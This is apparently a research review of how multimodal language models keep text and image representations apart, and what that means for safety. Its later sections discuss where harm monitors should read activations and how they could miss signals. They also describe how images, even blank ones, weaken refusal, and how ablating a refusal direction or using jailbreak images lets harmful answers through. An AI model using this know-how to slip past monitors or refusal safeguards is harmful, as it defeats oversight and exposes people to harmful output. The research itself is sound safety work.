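Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, so no cluster contained both text and images. LLaVA's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers. Even at 0.6, each cluster would be 92% one modality if text and image vectors were equally numerous and every cluster were equally mixed. This fits Kachko and colleagues' finding that most clusters in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL belong mainly to one modality. Both families therefore keep text and images at least partly separate, though to different degrees.

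Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, saw the same separation in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch in Chameleon's style, with speech as a third modality. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance, text, images and speech occupied distinct regions at layers 1, 5, 17 and 32 after only 4% of training. The separation is therefore not specific to the Chameleon weights that Meta released.

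### The end-of-image token

Text can still draw on an image that lies in a different region, because attention carries information between positions. To find which positions supply this information, Serra and colleagues gave the models 10,000 pictures of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by "This animal is a", and measured how the text's attention was spread across the image.

In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token, a marker placed right after the image, received 40% to 50% of that attention between layers 2 and 6. In Emu3 it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA it received 10% to 20% in the first 13 layers and less than 10% after that, with the rest spread over the ordinary image tokens.

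Attention alone doesn't show that a token carries useful information, so Serra and colleagues also compared each token's activations across pictures. For each token, they found every picture's 30 nearest neighbours and counted what share showed the same animal. Chance would give about 0.01. The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3. Chameleon-7B's last ordinary image token scored near zero, even though it received 66% to 86% of the attention in the middle and final layers. The ordinary image tokens in both models reflected the animal's identity in early layers but gradually lost this information after layer 10. The pattern was reversed in LLaVA, where the ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4 throughout and the end-of-image token fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1.

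The next experiment tested whether the models use this token. Serra and colleagues set the text's attention to zero for either the end-of-image token alone or all the ordinary image tokens. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 (a set of questions about photographs) and caption quality on COCO.

| Model | VQAv2 | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | COCO captions | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
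|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

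The caption results are the clearest. Blocking the single end-of-image token nearly destroys Chameleon-7B's captions, while blocking all 1,024 ordinary image tokens removes less than half of their quality. In the four models built on text-only language models, blocking the end-of-image token barely affects the captions, but blocking the other image tokens destroys them.

The question-answering scores are less reliable because a model can often guess the answer from the question. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 when they could barely caption a picture. The scores of 0.00 for LLaVA and Janus suggest that the intervention did more than hide the image and broke their ability to answer questions.

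Serra and colleagues' summary that one token dominates in both native models fits Chameleon better than Emu3. On VQAv2, blocking the ordinary image tokens reduced Emu3's performance more than blocking the end-of-image token did, possibly because the questions are often about details that a single summary vector omits. Chameleon-7B also has a smaller second channel, its last ordinary image token. Blocking only that token lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, most of the drop caused by blocking all 1,024. In Chameleon-34B, the same intervention made almost no difference.

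Janus shows why the blocking experiment was necessary. Its end-of-image token contains strong information about the image from the earliest layers, yet blocking it changes nothing. A probe could identify the animal from that token even though the text doesn't depend on it.

### Replacing one vector changes the animal

Serra and colleagues then tried to change what the models reported. They paired 20 kinds of animal, such as a cheetah with a bee-eater, and took 100 pictures of each. While a model processed one animal, they replaced the vector at its end-of-image token with the vector from a picture of the other. They compared the resulting next-word probabilities $q$ with the probabilities $p$ for the other picture, using

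$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i),$$

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical.

The replacement began to work about 30% of the way through the network. In both Chameleon models, similarity peaked at 0.86 and the other animal became the more probable answer in about 90% of cases. In Emu3, similarity peaked at 0.70 and the answer changed in this way in about 75% of cases. The same replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA. Because the experiment swaps the whole vector, it shows which position controls the answer but not whether the vector encodes the animal's identity along a single direction.

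Further training can remove this dependence on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,000 examples while hiding the token from the text. When they later blocked the token, performance was close to normal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left the dependence in place. These models therefore learn to pass image information through a single token, though their architecture doesn't require it.

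### Why joint training did not merge the modalities

Text and images can share every weight in a network and still occupy separate regions of activation space. Chameleon's training loss covers image tokens as well as text tokens. The model scores each possible next token $v$ as $u_v^\top x$, where $x$ is the final activation and $u_v$ is a learned vector for that token. Inside an image, the next token is nearly always another image token. A component of $x$ that raises the scores of all image tokens and lowers those of all text tokens is therefore useful at every image position, and the opposite component is useful in text. Training therefore favors keeping text and image activations apart, especially near the output, where Emu3's cosine falls to zero.

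Nothing in the loss directly pushes the other way. CLIP's training rewards similar vectors for a picture and its caption, but next-token prediction only rewards correct predictions. Attention can supply the information for these without merging the regions. When text position $i$ attends to image position $j$ with weight $a_{ij}$, an attention head adds

$$a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the text position. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ can turn a vector from the image region into one that the text positions can use. Chameleon can therefore describe a cheetah accurately without ever representing the picture in the same region as the word.

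Separate processing may be more efficient. Liang and colleagues gave each modality its own weights and connected the modalities through attention. Their 7-billion-parameter version matched an ordinary Chameleon-style model using 55.8% of the training compute. The separation also matters for behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that intervening along the direction between text and images harms spatial reasoning in both sizes of Chameleon.

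### Which design choice is responsible

Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors act together: the model generates images as well as text, it is trained from scratch, and its image codes capture local appearance instead of meaning. VILA-U and Janus help narrow down the cause. Like Chameleon, VILA-U uses discrete image codes and includes image tokens in its loss, but its text and image representations mix in late layers and its text draws on many image tokens. Neither discrete codes nor image generation is therefore enough to keep the representations apart and pass the image through a single token. Janus is weaker evidence because it processes the images it reads through a different pathway from the ones it generates.

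The remaining factors are training from scratch and low-level image codes. The study cannot separate them because Chameleon and Emu3 have both, while VILA-U and Janus start from text models and use image features already aligned with language. Separating them would require a text model extended with Emu3's image codes, or a model trained from scratch on text-aligned codes. Image generation could also still be necessary. Gemma 4 12B would be a useful test because it was trained from scratch without an encoder but produces only text.

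### Does a shared tokenizer remove the gap?

Serra and colleagues measured a large modality gap in Chameleon and Emu3. This contradicts Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Mind the Gap No More* that a model with one vocabulary for all modalities has no modality gap at any layer, and who name these two models as examples.

Li, Jin and colleagues define the gap at layer $l$ as the distance between the two modalities' average vectors, $c_A$ and $c_B$, relative to the spread within each:

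$$\Delta^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert c_A^{(l)} - c_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big((\sigma_A^{(l)})^2 + (\sigma_B^{(l)})^2\big)}} .$$

Their proof has two steps. First, suppose that before training, all tokens draw their $d$-dimensional vectors from one normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. With $|V_A|$ and $|V_B|$ tokens in the two vocabularies, the expected squared distance between the averages is

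$$d\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{|V_A|} + \frac{1}{|V_B|}\right),$$

which approaches zero as the vocabularies grow. Second, suppose each layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most $B$. After $l$ layers, the gap between the averages is then at most $B^l$ times the initial gap, so an initial gap of zero stays zero.

The first step holds only before training, and training Chameleon on 9.2 trillion tokens could have moved its vectors anywhere. The second step is wrong for a nonlinear network, because it treats a layer's average output as if it were the layer's output for the average input. Suppose two image tokens have the values −1 and 1 and two text tokens both have the value 0. Both averages are 0. If a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the image average becomes 0.5 and the text average stays 0, which creates a gap. The bound is also too loose to help with a real vocabulary, where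 the initial gap is small but not zero. With $B = 1.5$, it allows the gap to grow about 85,000-fold over 28 layers.

The experiment used DNA instead of images. Li, Jin and colleagues added 15,625 DNA tokens to Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained text model, and fine-tuned it. At the middle layer, DNA and text overlapped almost completely, while models with a separate DNA encoder kept a visible gap. But the team measured the gap only within the two directions of greatest variance, so separation along other directions would not appear. The model also had to predict only English answers, so its training, unlike Chameleon's, created no pressure to keep two kinds of output apart. Li, Jin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for image codes.

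In *FuseLIP*, Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) tested a model of the same name that passes text and image codes from one vocabulary through a single encoder. The encoder produces one vector per input for tasks such as matching pictures to captions. With random weights, the distance between the average image and text vectors was 0.72 in FuseLIP, compared with 1.04 and 1.24 in two models with separate encoders. After training, it was 0.42 in FuseLIP and 0.39 and 0.44 in the other two. The shared design gave FuseLIP a smaller gap at the start, but the advantage disappeared with training, even though FuseLIP's loss, unlike Chameleon's, rewards similar vectors for matching pictures and captions. The comparison with Chameleon's inner layers is indirect because FuseLIP doesn't generate text and these distances describe only its output vectors.

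### How early fusion and a lasting gap can both be true

Zhu and Wu concluded that native models fuse text and images earlier, which seems to contradict Serra and colleagues. The findings differ partly because the two studies share no native models. Zhu and Wu studied SOLO, EVE and SAIL, which start from text models, take in continuous image patches and produce only text, so they lack all three features that Serra and colleagues connect with the gap.

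The studies also measured different things. Zhu and Wu relied mainly on CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA subtracts averages, so unlike cosine similarity, it ignores a constant offset between text and images. Suppose each image vector is $(10, 0, s)$ and the matching text vector is $(0, 10, s)$, where $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and represents what the picture and caption have in common. After subtracting the averages, the two sets are identical, so CKA is 1, which indicates perfect alignment, but the cosine between a picture and its caption never exceeds 0.01, which indicates almost no relation.

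The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about LLaVA's cosine of 0.5. Adding a fourth component of 10 to every vector in the example would raise the cosine from nearly 0 to about 0.5, so a higher cosine can come from something that all tokens share and that is unrelated to meaning. Comparing matching picture–caption pairs with mismatched ones would show how much of LLaVA's rise depends on content.

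Low cosine is ambiguous too, because either a constant offset or a rotation can cause it, and re-centring would correct only the offset.

Information can pass between modalities early while their representations stay separate. In Chameleon-7B, text positions attend heavily to the end-of-image token by layer 2, even though text and image vectors remain nearly orthogonal through all 32 layers. The term "early fusion" accurately describes how Chameleon is built, and may also describe when information starts to flow, but we can infer little from it about where the representations end up.

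### Token position and harm monitors

These findings suggest that the choice of token position may matter as much as the choice of layer for harm monitors. None of these studies tested this on harmful images, but if models represent a violent scene the way they represent an animal's identity, the best position to monitor differs between models. In Chameleon, a monitor would read the ordinary image tokens in early layers and the end-of-image token from about a third of the way through the layers. In LLaVA, it would read the ordinary image tokens throughout, and the end-of-image token would be a poor choice.

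A monitor that averages over all image positions could therefore work in LLaVA but miss the most useful signal in Chameleon, where the end-of-image token would be only one of the 1,025 positions averaged. Position can also distort comparisons of depth. If only the ordinary image tokens were probed, harmful content in Chameleon might seem to fade after layer 10 when it had moved to another token. A fair comparison between fusion designs would require probing several positions at every layer.

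The evidence for these predictions has limits. The nearest-neighbour test measures whether pictures of the same animal end up close together, and a trained linear probe can often find information that this test misses. Chameleon's ordinary image tokens may therefore remain useful to a monitor in later layers. They may also be better for finding small details, such as a weapon in the corner of a photograph, if the end-of-image token mainly summarises the whole scene. Fine-tuning can also redistribute the information, so developers would need to recheck any single-token monitor after training the model further.

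*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found that a defence that acts on Chameleon's internal representations, trained only on text, also protected the model against adversarial images. A wide gap between text and images therefore doesn't stop every text-based defence from carrying over to images. But the harmful requests were written in text, so the result doesn't show that such a defence would recognise harm that appears only in a picture.

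## Where the direction separating text from images affects behaviour

A probe may detect a difference between text and image representations that later layers ignore. Removing the direction that separates them and measuring the effect on performance can test whether the model uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed this direction in ten multimodal configurations from six model families while the models solved problems written entirely in text. If a model gets worse at such a problem, it was using something along that direction even with no image present.

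### Removing the direction from text-only problems

The intervention is ablation with an adjustable strength $\alpha$, along the normalised difference between the average text and image representations:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(h^\top v)\,v .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes an activation's whole component along $v$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it. Zhang and colleagues applied this edit to the residual stream after chosen layers.

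The main tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In the spatial task, called "navigate", a model reads a list of moves and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In the control task, it evaluates Boolean expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". With $\Delta$ for the change in accuracy on 250 problems, the selectivity score is

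$$\mathrm{DD} = \Delta_{\text{control}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}},$$

which is positive when the spatial task suffers more. Removing the direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6, for a score of 33.2.

None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. This is a fairly weak control, because a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested 20 random directions scaled to remove as much from each token as the text–image direction did. Over layers 0 to 7, these scaled directions had an average score of −1.9, compared with 15.2 for the text–image direction.

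So this direction has an effect that others don't, but the Chameleon result is poor evidence that it carries spatial reasoning. Chameleon-7B answered 42% of these yes-or-no questions correctly before the intervention, which is worse than guessing, and about 14% afterwards. A model that had lost only its spatial reasoning should score around 50% by guessing, so the intervention must also have changed how the model answers, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The size of the drop also depends on the protocol, since the same removal at layer 5 lowered accuracy by only 13.2 points in a separate run.

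Qwen3-VL provides better evidence. Intervening on the direction lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 68.7% to 26.0% on multiple-choice questions about how a described scene looks from another viewpoint, where chance is 25%. The model still gave complete answers about 99% of the time, and intervening on random directions changed these scores by at most 4 points. But the direction also carries non-spatial information, since Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 100% to 29% on recalling colours and materials from descriptions with no spatial relations.

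Some of this dependence existed before the image training. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model of the same family, and still got a selectivity score of 18.5. Multimodal training can strengthen such a dependence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that removing spatial features from PaliGemma 2 did about three times as much damage after instruction tuning as before.

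Comparing Chameleon with the text model LLaMA-7B gives little evidence that multimodal training introduced the effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did, because Chameleon's direction barely mattered in LLaMA-7B. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so there is no reason for a direction in its activation space to represent the same thing in LLaMA's.

### Which layers matter most

The layers where removal did the most selective damage differ widely between models. The table counts layers from 0.

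| Model | Layers in total | Removal matters most at | $\alpha$ | Selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 32 | 5 | 1.0 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | 48 | 12–23; also 36–47 | 1.0 | 33.2; 22.0 |
| Emu3 | 32 | 0–7; also 24–31 | 0.5 | 20.8; 17.2 |
| Liquid | 28 | 27 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | 28 | 21–27 | 0.5 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 30 | 22–28 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 3 | 1.0 | other tasks |
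| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 8 | 1.0 | other tasks |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 8 | 1.0 | other tasks |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 6–18 | 1.0 | other tasks |

The scores can't be used to rank the models because Zhang and colleagues computed the direction in different ways. They used vocabulary embeddings for Chameleon-7B, random-pixel images for Qwen3-VL, and photographs for BAGEL and Janus-Pro. When they recomputed Qwen3-VL-8B's direction from photographs, its score rose from 30.0 to 79.3. They also tested Qwen3-VL on different tasks (questions about coloured objects and a logic puzzle about who is lying) because removing the direction barely affected navigation in the 8B model.

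Zhang and colleagues attribute the position of the critical layer to where visual information enters the language model, which they say is early in Chameleon and Qwen3-VL and late in Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. The models' documentation contradicts this. In *Liquid*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe adding 8,192 image codes to the vocabulary of a text model, Gemma-7B, and training it further on text and images. The codes come from Chameleon's image tokenizer and enter at the input. Liquid and Chameleon-7B therefore take in images in the same way, yet the critical layer is the last one in Liquid and the sixth in Chameleon.

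BAGEL and Janus-Pro also receive images at the input (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*; Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Janus-Pro*). Qwen3-VL adds extra encoder features in its first three layers, well before layer 8, but these seem to matter less than the features at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* describes a test in which an object had one colour in the input features and another in the later ones. Changing the input features changed 65–74% of the 8B and 32B models' answers about the object's colour, while changing the later features changed none.

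A looser version of the idea is that removing the direction affects behaviour in the layers where text draws on image information. Chameleon-7B fits, since layer 5 is within the range where Serra and colleagues found text attending heavily to the end-of-image token. Emu3 fits less well, because that attention became strong only after layer 10, while removal has its most robust effect in layers 0 to 7.

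The late layers may instead matter because they are close to the output. Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro all generate images as well as text, and Liquid's last-layer activations are converted into scores for the next token. Liquid uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them, so removing a text–image direction at that layer could directly change the scores of text tokens relative to image tokens. Liquid's accuracy can also drop abruptly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the direction from layers 21 to 27 together, raising $\alpha$ from 0.50 to 0.55 cut navigation accuracy from 44.8% to 8.8%. This looks more like a failure to produce answers than a gradual loss of spatial information, though nobody has tested that explanation.

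Results from Chameleon-30B complicate both accounts. It takes in images the same way as the 7B model, but seven ways of estimating or removing a direction produced no selective effect. Zhang and colleagues then estimated a new direction by passing real photographs through the model's tokenizer and averaging the activations in full image-and-text sequences. Removing this direction from layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left accuracy on Boolean expressions almost unchanged. Removing it from layers 36 to 47 also had a selective effect, but removing it from the layers between did not. Size or training can therefore change which layers matter, even when images enter the model the same way.

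The same procedure in Chameleon-7B gave a direction nearly at right angles to the original one, and removing this second direction was also selectively harmful. The text–image direction is therefore not unique, and a null result may only mean that the researchers estimated the wrong one. A positive result may also depend on the inputs used to estimate the direction. In Emu3, the late effect in layers 24 to 31 appeared when Zhang and colleagues built the direction from random image codes but vanished when they used photographs.

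### Readable without being usable

BAGEL and Janus-Pro each use a SigLIP encoder to produce tokens for understanding images and a separate encoder to produce tokens for generating them. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compute two directions in the same language model, one from text to understanding tokens and one from text to generation tokens. They call these the understanding and generation paths, but the names describe only which image tokens they used to measure each direction. Deng and colleagues explain that BAGEL processes text with the same weights as understanding tokens and reserves a second set for generation tokens, so a text-only problem never passes through the generation weights.

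In BAGEL, removing the generation direction gave a selectivity score of 16.8. Removing the understanding direction did not selectively harm navigation, as its score of −10.9 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, at layer 27, a probe given only an activation's position along the understanding direction could tell navigation problems from Boolean ones with 73% accuracy, clearly better than along random directions.

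This probe may have detected little more than vocabulary, since only one of the two tasks contains words about steps and turns. A stricter probe used only navigation problems and predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. In BAGEL, it was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The activations therefore contain real spatial information, but the probe read all dimensions, so it doesn't show that this information lies along the understanding direction. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 16 main directions of text–image difference for understanding tokens, scores fell by 32.3 points on control tasks and 19.7 points on spatial tasks. The spatial information seems to be mixed with a lot of other information that the model needs.

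Zhang and colleagues describe the generation direction as a compact carrier of spatial information. That description seems overstated, because the same intervention on BAGEL also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, by 53.6 points.

Janus-Pro does not clearly reproduce the contrast between the paths. Zhang and colleagues ran it on all 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with these changes in accuracy on the two main ones:

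| Direction removed from Janus-Pro | Navigation | Boolean expressions | Selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | −28.7 | −7.3 | 21.4 |
| Understanding | −24.0 | −4.7 | 19.3 |

On this pair of tasks, the understanding direction is nearly as selective as the generation direction. It is also hard to interpret. At the first layer, the vectors for Janus-Pro's understanding tokens are about eight times as long as those for its text tokens, so a direction between the two averages largely reflects length. The evidence that generation produces the usable direction therefore comes mainly from BAGEL.

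Better evidence supports the broader point that the directions a probe can read can differ from those the model uses. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text–image direction at layer 8 lowered the score on the coloured-objects task by 75.7 points and left performance on the control task intact. But a probe along that direction distinguished navigation problems from Boolean ones with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch for truthfulness in the text model Gemma-2-9B. The features that a truth probe relied on and those that drove the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used.

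### The same test on harmful content

The navigation results don't show where a model uses a harmful concept. Studies of harmful content, mostly outside vision, also find that a probe can detect a concept in a model's activations where the model doesn't use it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harmfulness probes on written requests to eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank as refusal weakened.

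In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ran the layer-by-layer removal on spoken requests. Their models attach a speech encoder to a text model, much as adapter-based models attach an image encoder. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction between harmful and benign requests separated the two almost perfectly at every layer tested. Removing that direction at layer 16 lowered the model's preference for opening with a refusal by 7.10, compared with 0.10 at layer 8. Removing random directions changed the preference by at most 0.02.

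The benign requests were generated from templates. With naturally worded ones, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, so much of the original figure may reflect phrasing. The change in the first word also didn't reliably change the answer. Removal turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of the refusals from DeSTA, another of the five models.

The closest evidence for images comes from *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which compares pairs of safe and unsafe inputs that differ either in one word or in an edited part of the picture. In three vision-language models, the directions from safe to unsafe inputs for the two kinds of pair had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and a direction estimated from image pairs could change the verdict on text pairs. This is direct evidence of a shared, usable direction for danger. But the two models named in this analysis,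 Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, are adapter-based, so we can't tell from this result what early fusion would change.

The text–image direction can affect safety. A 2026 paper, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, reports removing the average shift that images cause at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 63 jailbreak prompts with images, this brought the refusal rate back to 62%, compared with 14–22% when the prompt told the model to ignore the image.

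A full version of Zhang and colleagues' experiment would compute a harmfulness direction at every layer, once from harmful and harmless sentences and once from photographs containing no writing. Researchers would need to choose the token position carefully. *HARC* (2026) takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a later token, because the two positions give different vectors. Researchers would then remove each direction at one layer at a time, with the same $\alpha$ in every model, and check both whether the model refuses and whether it still calls the content dangerous when asked. Controls would include random directions that remove the same amount and a direction between two sets of harmless inputs.

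A matched pair such as SAIL and its adapter-based counterpart would be the most informative models to compare. If removing the direction affected behaviour at different depths in the two models, and the difference exceeded the variation between training runs of one design, the encoder would be the likely cause. Separately, removing the text-derived direction while the models process harmful photographs would test whether each model uses the same direction for text and images.

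## Adapter models: safety layers that respond to text but not to images

In a chat model with safety training, harmful and harmless requests produce activations that diverge mainly in a few consecutive layers near the middle of the network. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified these layers in text-only models and named them safety layers. An adapter-based model inherits them from its text model, but in the models studied so far, a harmful picture usually doesn't affect them as a harmful sentence does. One explanation is that the model recognises the harm too late to refuse. Another is that it recognises the harm but doesn't connect it to refusal.

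### Comparing requests layer by layer

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, looked for safety layers in Llama 3.2 Vision, which reads images through cross-attention. They sampled 100 pairs of harmless requests and 100 pairs that matched a harmless request with a harmful one. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two final-token activations in each pair and averaged the results. With $N$ and $N'$ for harmless requests, $M$ for a harmful one and a bar for the average, the gap at layer $l$ is

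$$g^{(l)} = \overline{\cos\big(h_N^{(l)},\,h_{N'}^{(l)}\big)} \;-\; \overline{\cos\big(h_N^{(l)},\,h_M^{(l)}\big)} .$$

The first average measures how much two harmless requests differ just because they cover different topics. A positive gap means harmful requests differ from harmless ones by more than that.

For text, the gap opened around layer 9, peaked near layer 20 and then narrowed. When the team repeated the comparison with image–text requests in which the harm came from the image, they found no significant gap in layers 9 to 20. Lack of access to the image is unlikely to explain this, because the model's cross-attention layers let the text positions draw on the image about twice before layer 9 and four or five times by layer 20.

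Activations can still contain a trace of the harm when the gap is missing, because cosine similarity also depends on the rest of the vector. Suppose that all harmless activations at some layer equal one vector of length 10, and that harm adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. The angle between harmful and harmless activations is then 5.7 degrees. If an image lengthens the shared vector to 30, the angle shrinks to 1.9 degrees and the gap in cosine shrinks to about a ninth of its former size, but a linear probe would still separate the two groups perfectly.

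### How vision weakens safety learned from text

Training on images can damage the safety layers. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B into a vision-language model with LLaVA's training data, after filtering out unsafe text and images. The model still gave harmful answers to 54.4% of harmful text requests, up from 10.4% before the training. On benchmarks that include images, the rate was 96.2%.

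The team then gave the model the same harmful questions before and after vision training and compared its activations. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in deeper layers. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as the safety layers, but the deepest layers changed most, so these figures alone don't single out the safety layers. Stronger evidence came from freezing layers during vision training. Freezing layers 6 to 14 preserved some of the model's safety, while safety still declined when the team froze layers 15 to 31 instead.

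Freezing the safety layers helped mainly with harmful text and only modestly with harmful image–text requests, so preserving these layers isn't enough to make them respond to images. It is also unclear what vision training damages. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, fell from 68% to 19.6% after vision training. The model may still recognise harm but have become less inclined to refuse requests of any kind. Lee and colleagues say the link between the altered layers and the lost safety needs further investigation.

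Images can also weaken refusal while a model is running, with no further change to its weights. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave three models harmful written requests that make sense without a picture. They varied what came with the request and measured how often the answer was unsafe, in per cent:

| Added to the harmful request | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
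|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Photograph with noise | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Caption of the photograph | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Nothing | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

A blank image raised the rate of unsafe answers about as much as a photograph did, so the picture's content hardly mattered. The effect was smaller on a second set of requests, made up of known jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% with photographs and 12.7% with text alone.

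When Liu and colleagues plotted the final-token activations from the last layer, inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from inputs without one. They argue that an image moves activations out of the region where the text model learned to refuse. In support of this, subtracting the shift caused by a meaningless image cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to between 3% and 5%. However, the shift does not fully explain changes in refusal in every model. For Kimi-VL and one LLaVA checkpoint, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that refusal changed without a change in the refusal signal.

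Classifiers trained on text also fail when an image is present. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the output of each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B to separate safe from unsafe text requests. On a second text dataset, about 85% of these classifiers were more than 80% accurate. On image–text requests, nearly all of them fell to chance. A constant shift alone could cause this, because it would leave the boundary learned from text in the wrong place. But *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that linear classifiers struggled with image–text requests even when trained on them, which suggests that the shift is only part of the problem.

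Liu and colleagues' result concerns harmful text that a model stops refusing once an image is present, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision's layers show no gap between harmful and harmless inputs when the harm comes from the picture. Damaged safety layers are a poor explanation for this missing gap, because the model's layers still separate harmful from harmless text. The source of the image features may play some part, since *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the layers of the image encoder.

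### Does the model recognise harm too late?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that vision-language models judge whether an input is safe before they have fully understood it. They use "safety layers" differently, to mean the layers containing the attention heads that matter most to refusal. To find these heads, they removed heads one at a time and measured how far the main direction of the final-layer activations rotated. They did this on 100 harmful image–text requests that the model had refused, and excluded heads that also ranked highly on 100 harmless ones.

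Most of the remaining heads were in the earlier layers. Removing the top five heads raised the rate of harmful answers to previously refused requests by 67 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v2 and by 59 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The team then plotted MiniGPT-v2's final-token activations in two dimensions, layer by layer. Harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in early layers, separated most clearly around layer 15 and overlapped again in deeper layers. On this account, the early heads act before the model's activations clearly distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

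The separation at layer 15 may reflect the type of image or question rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless inputs came from different datasets. The harmful inputs included FigStep, which shows instructions as text inside images, while the harmless ones included questions about everyday photographs and school science.

The timing is also less clear-cut than the theory requires. Wang and colleagues' defence, based on their finding, uses information from layer 15 to modify layer 13, which they had identified as a safety layer. At least one safety layer is therefore only two layers before the supposed point of understanding.

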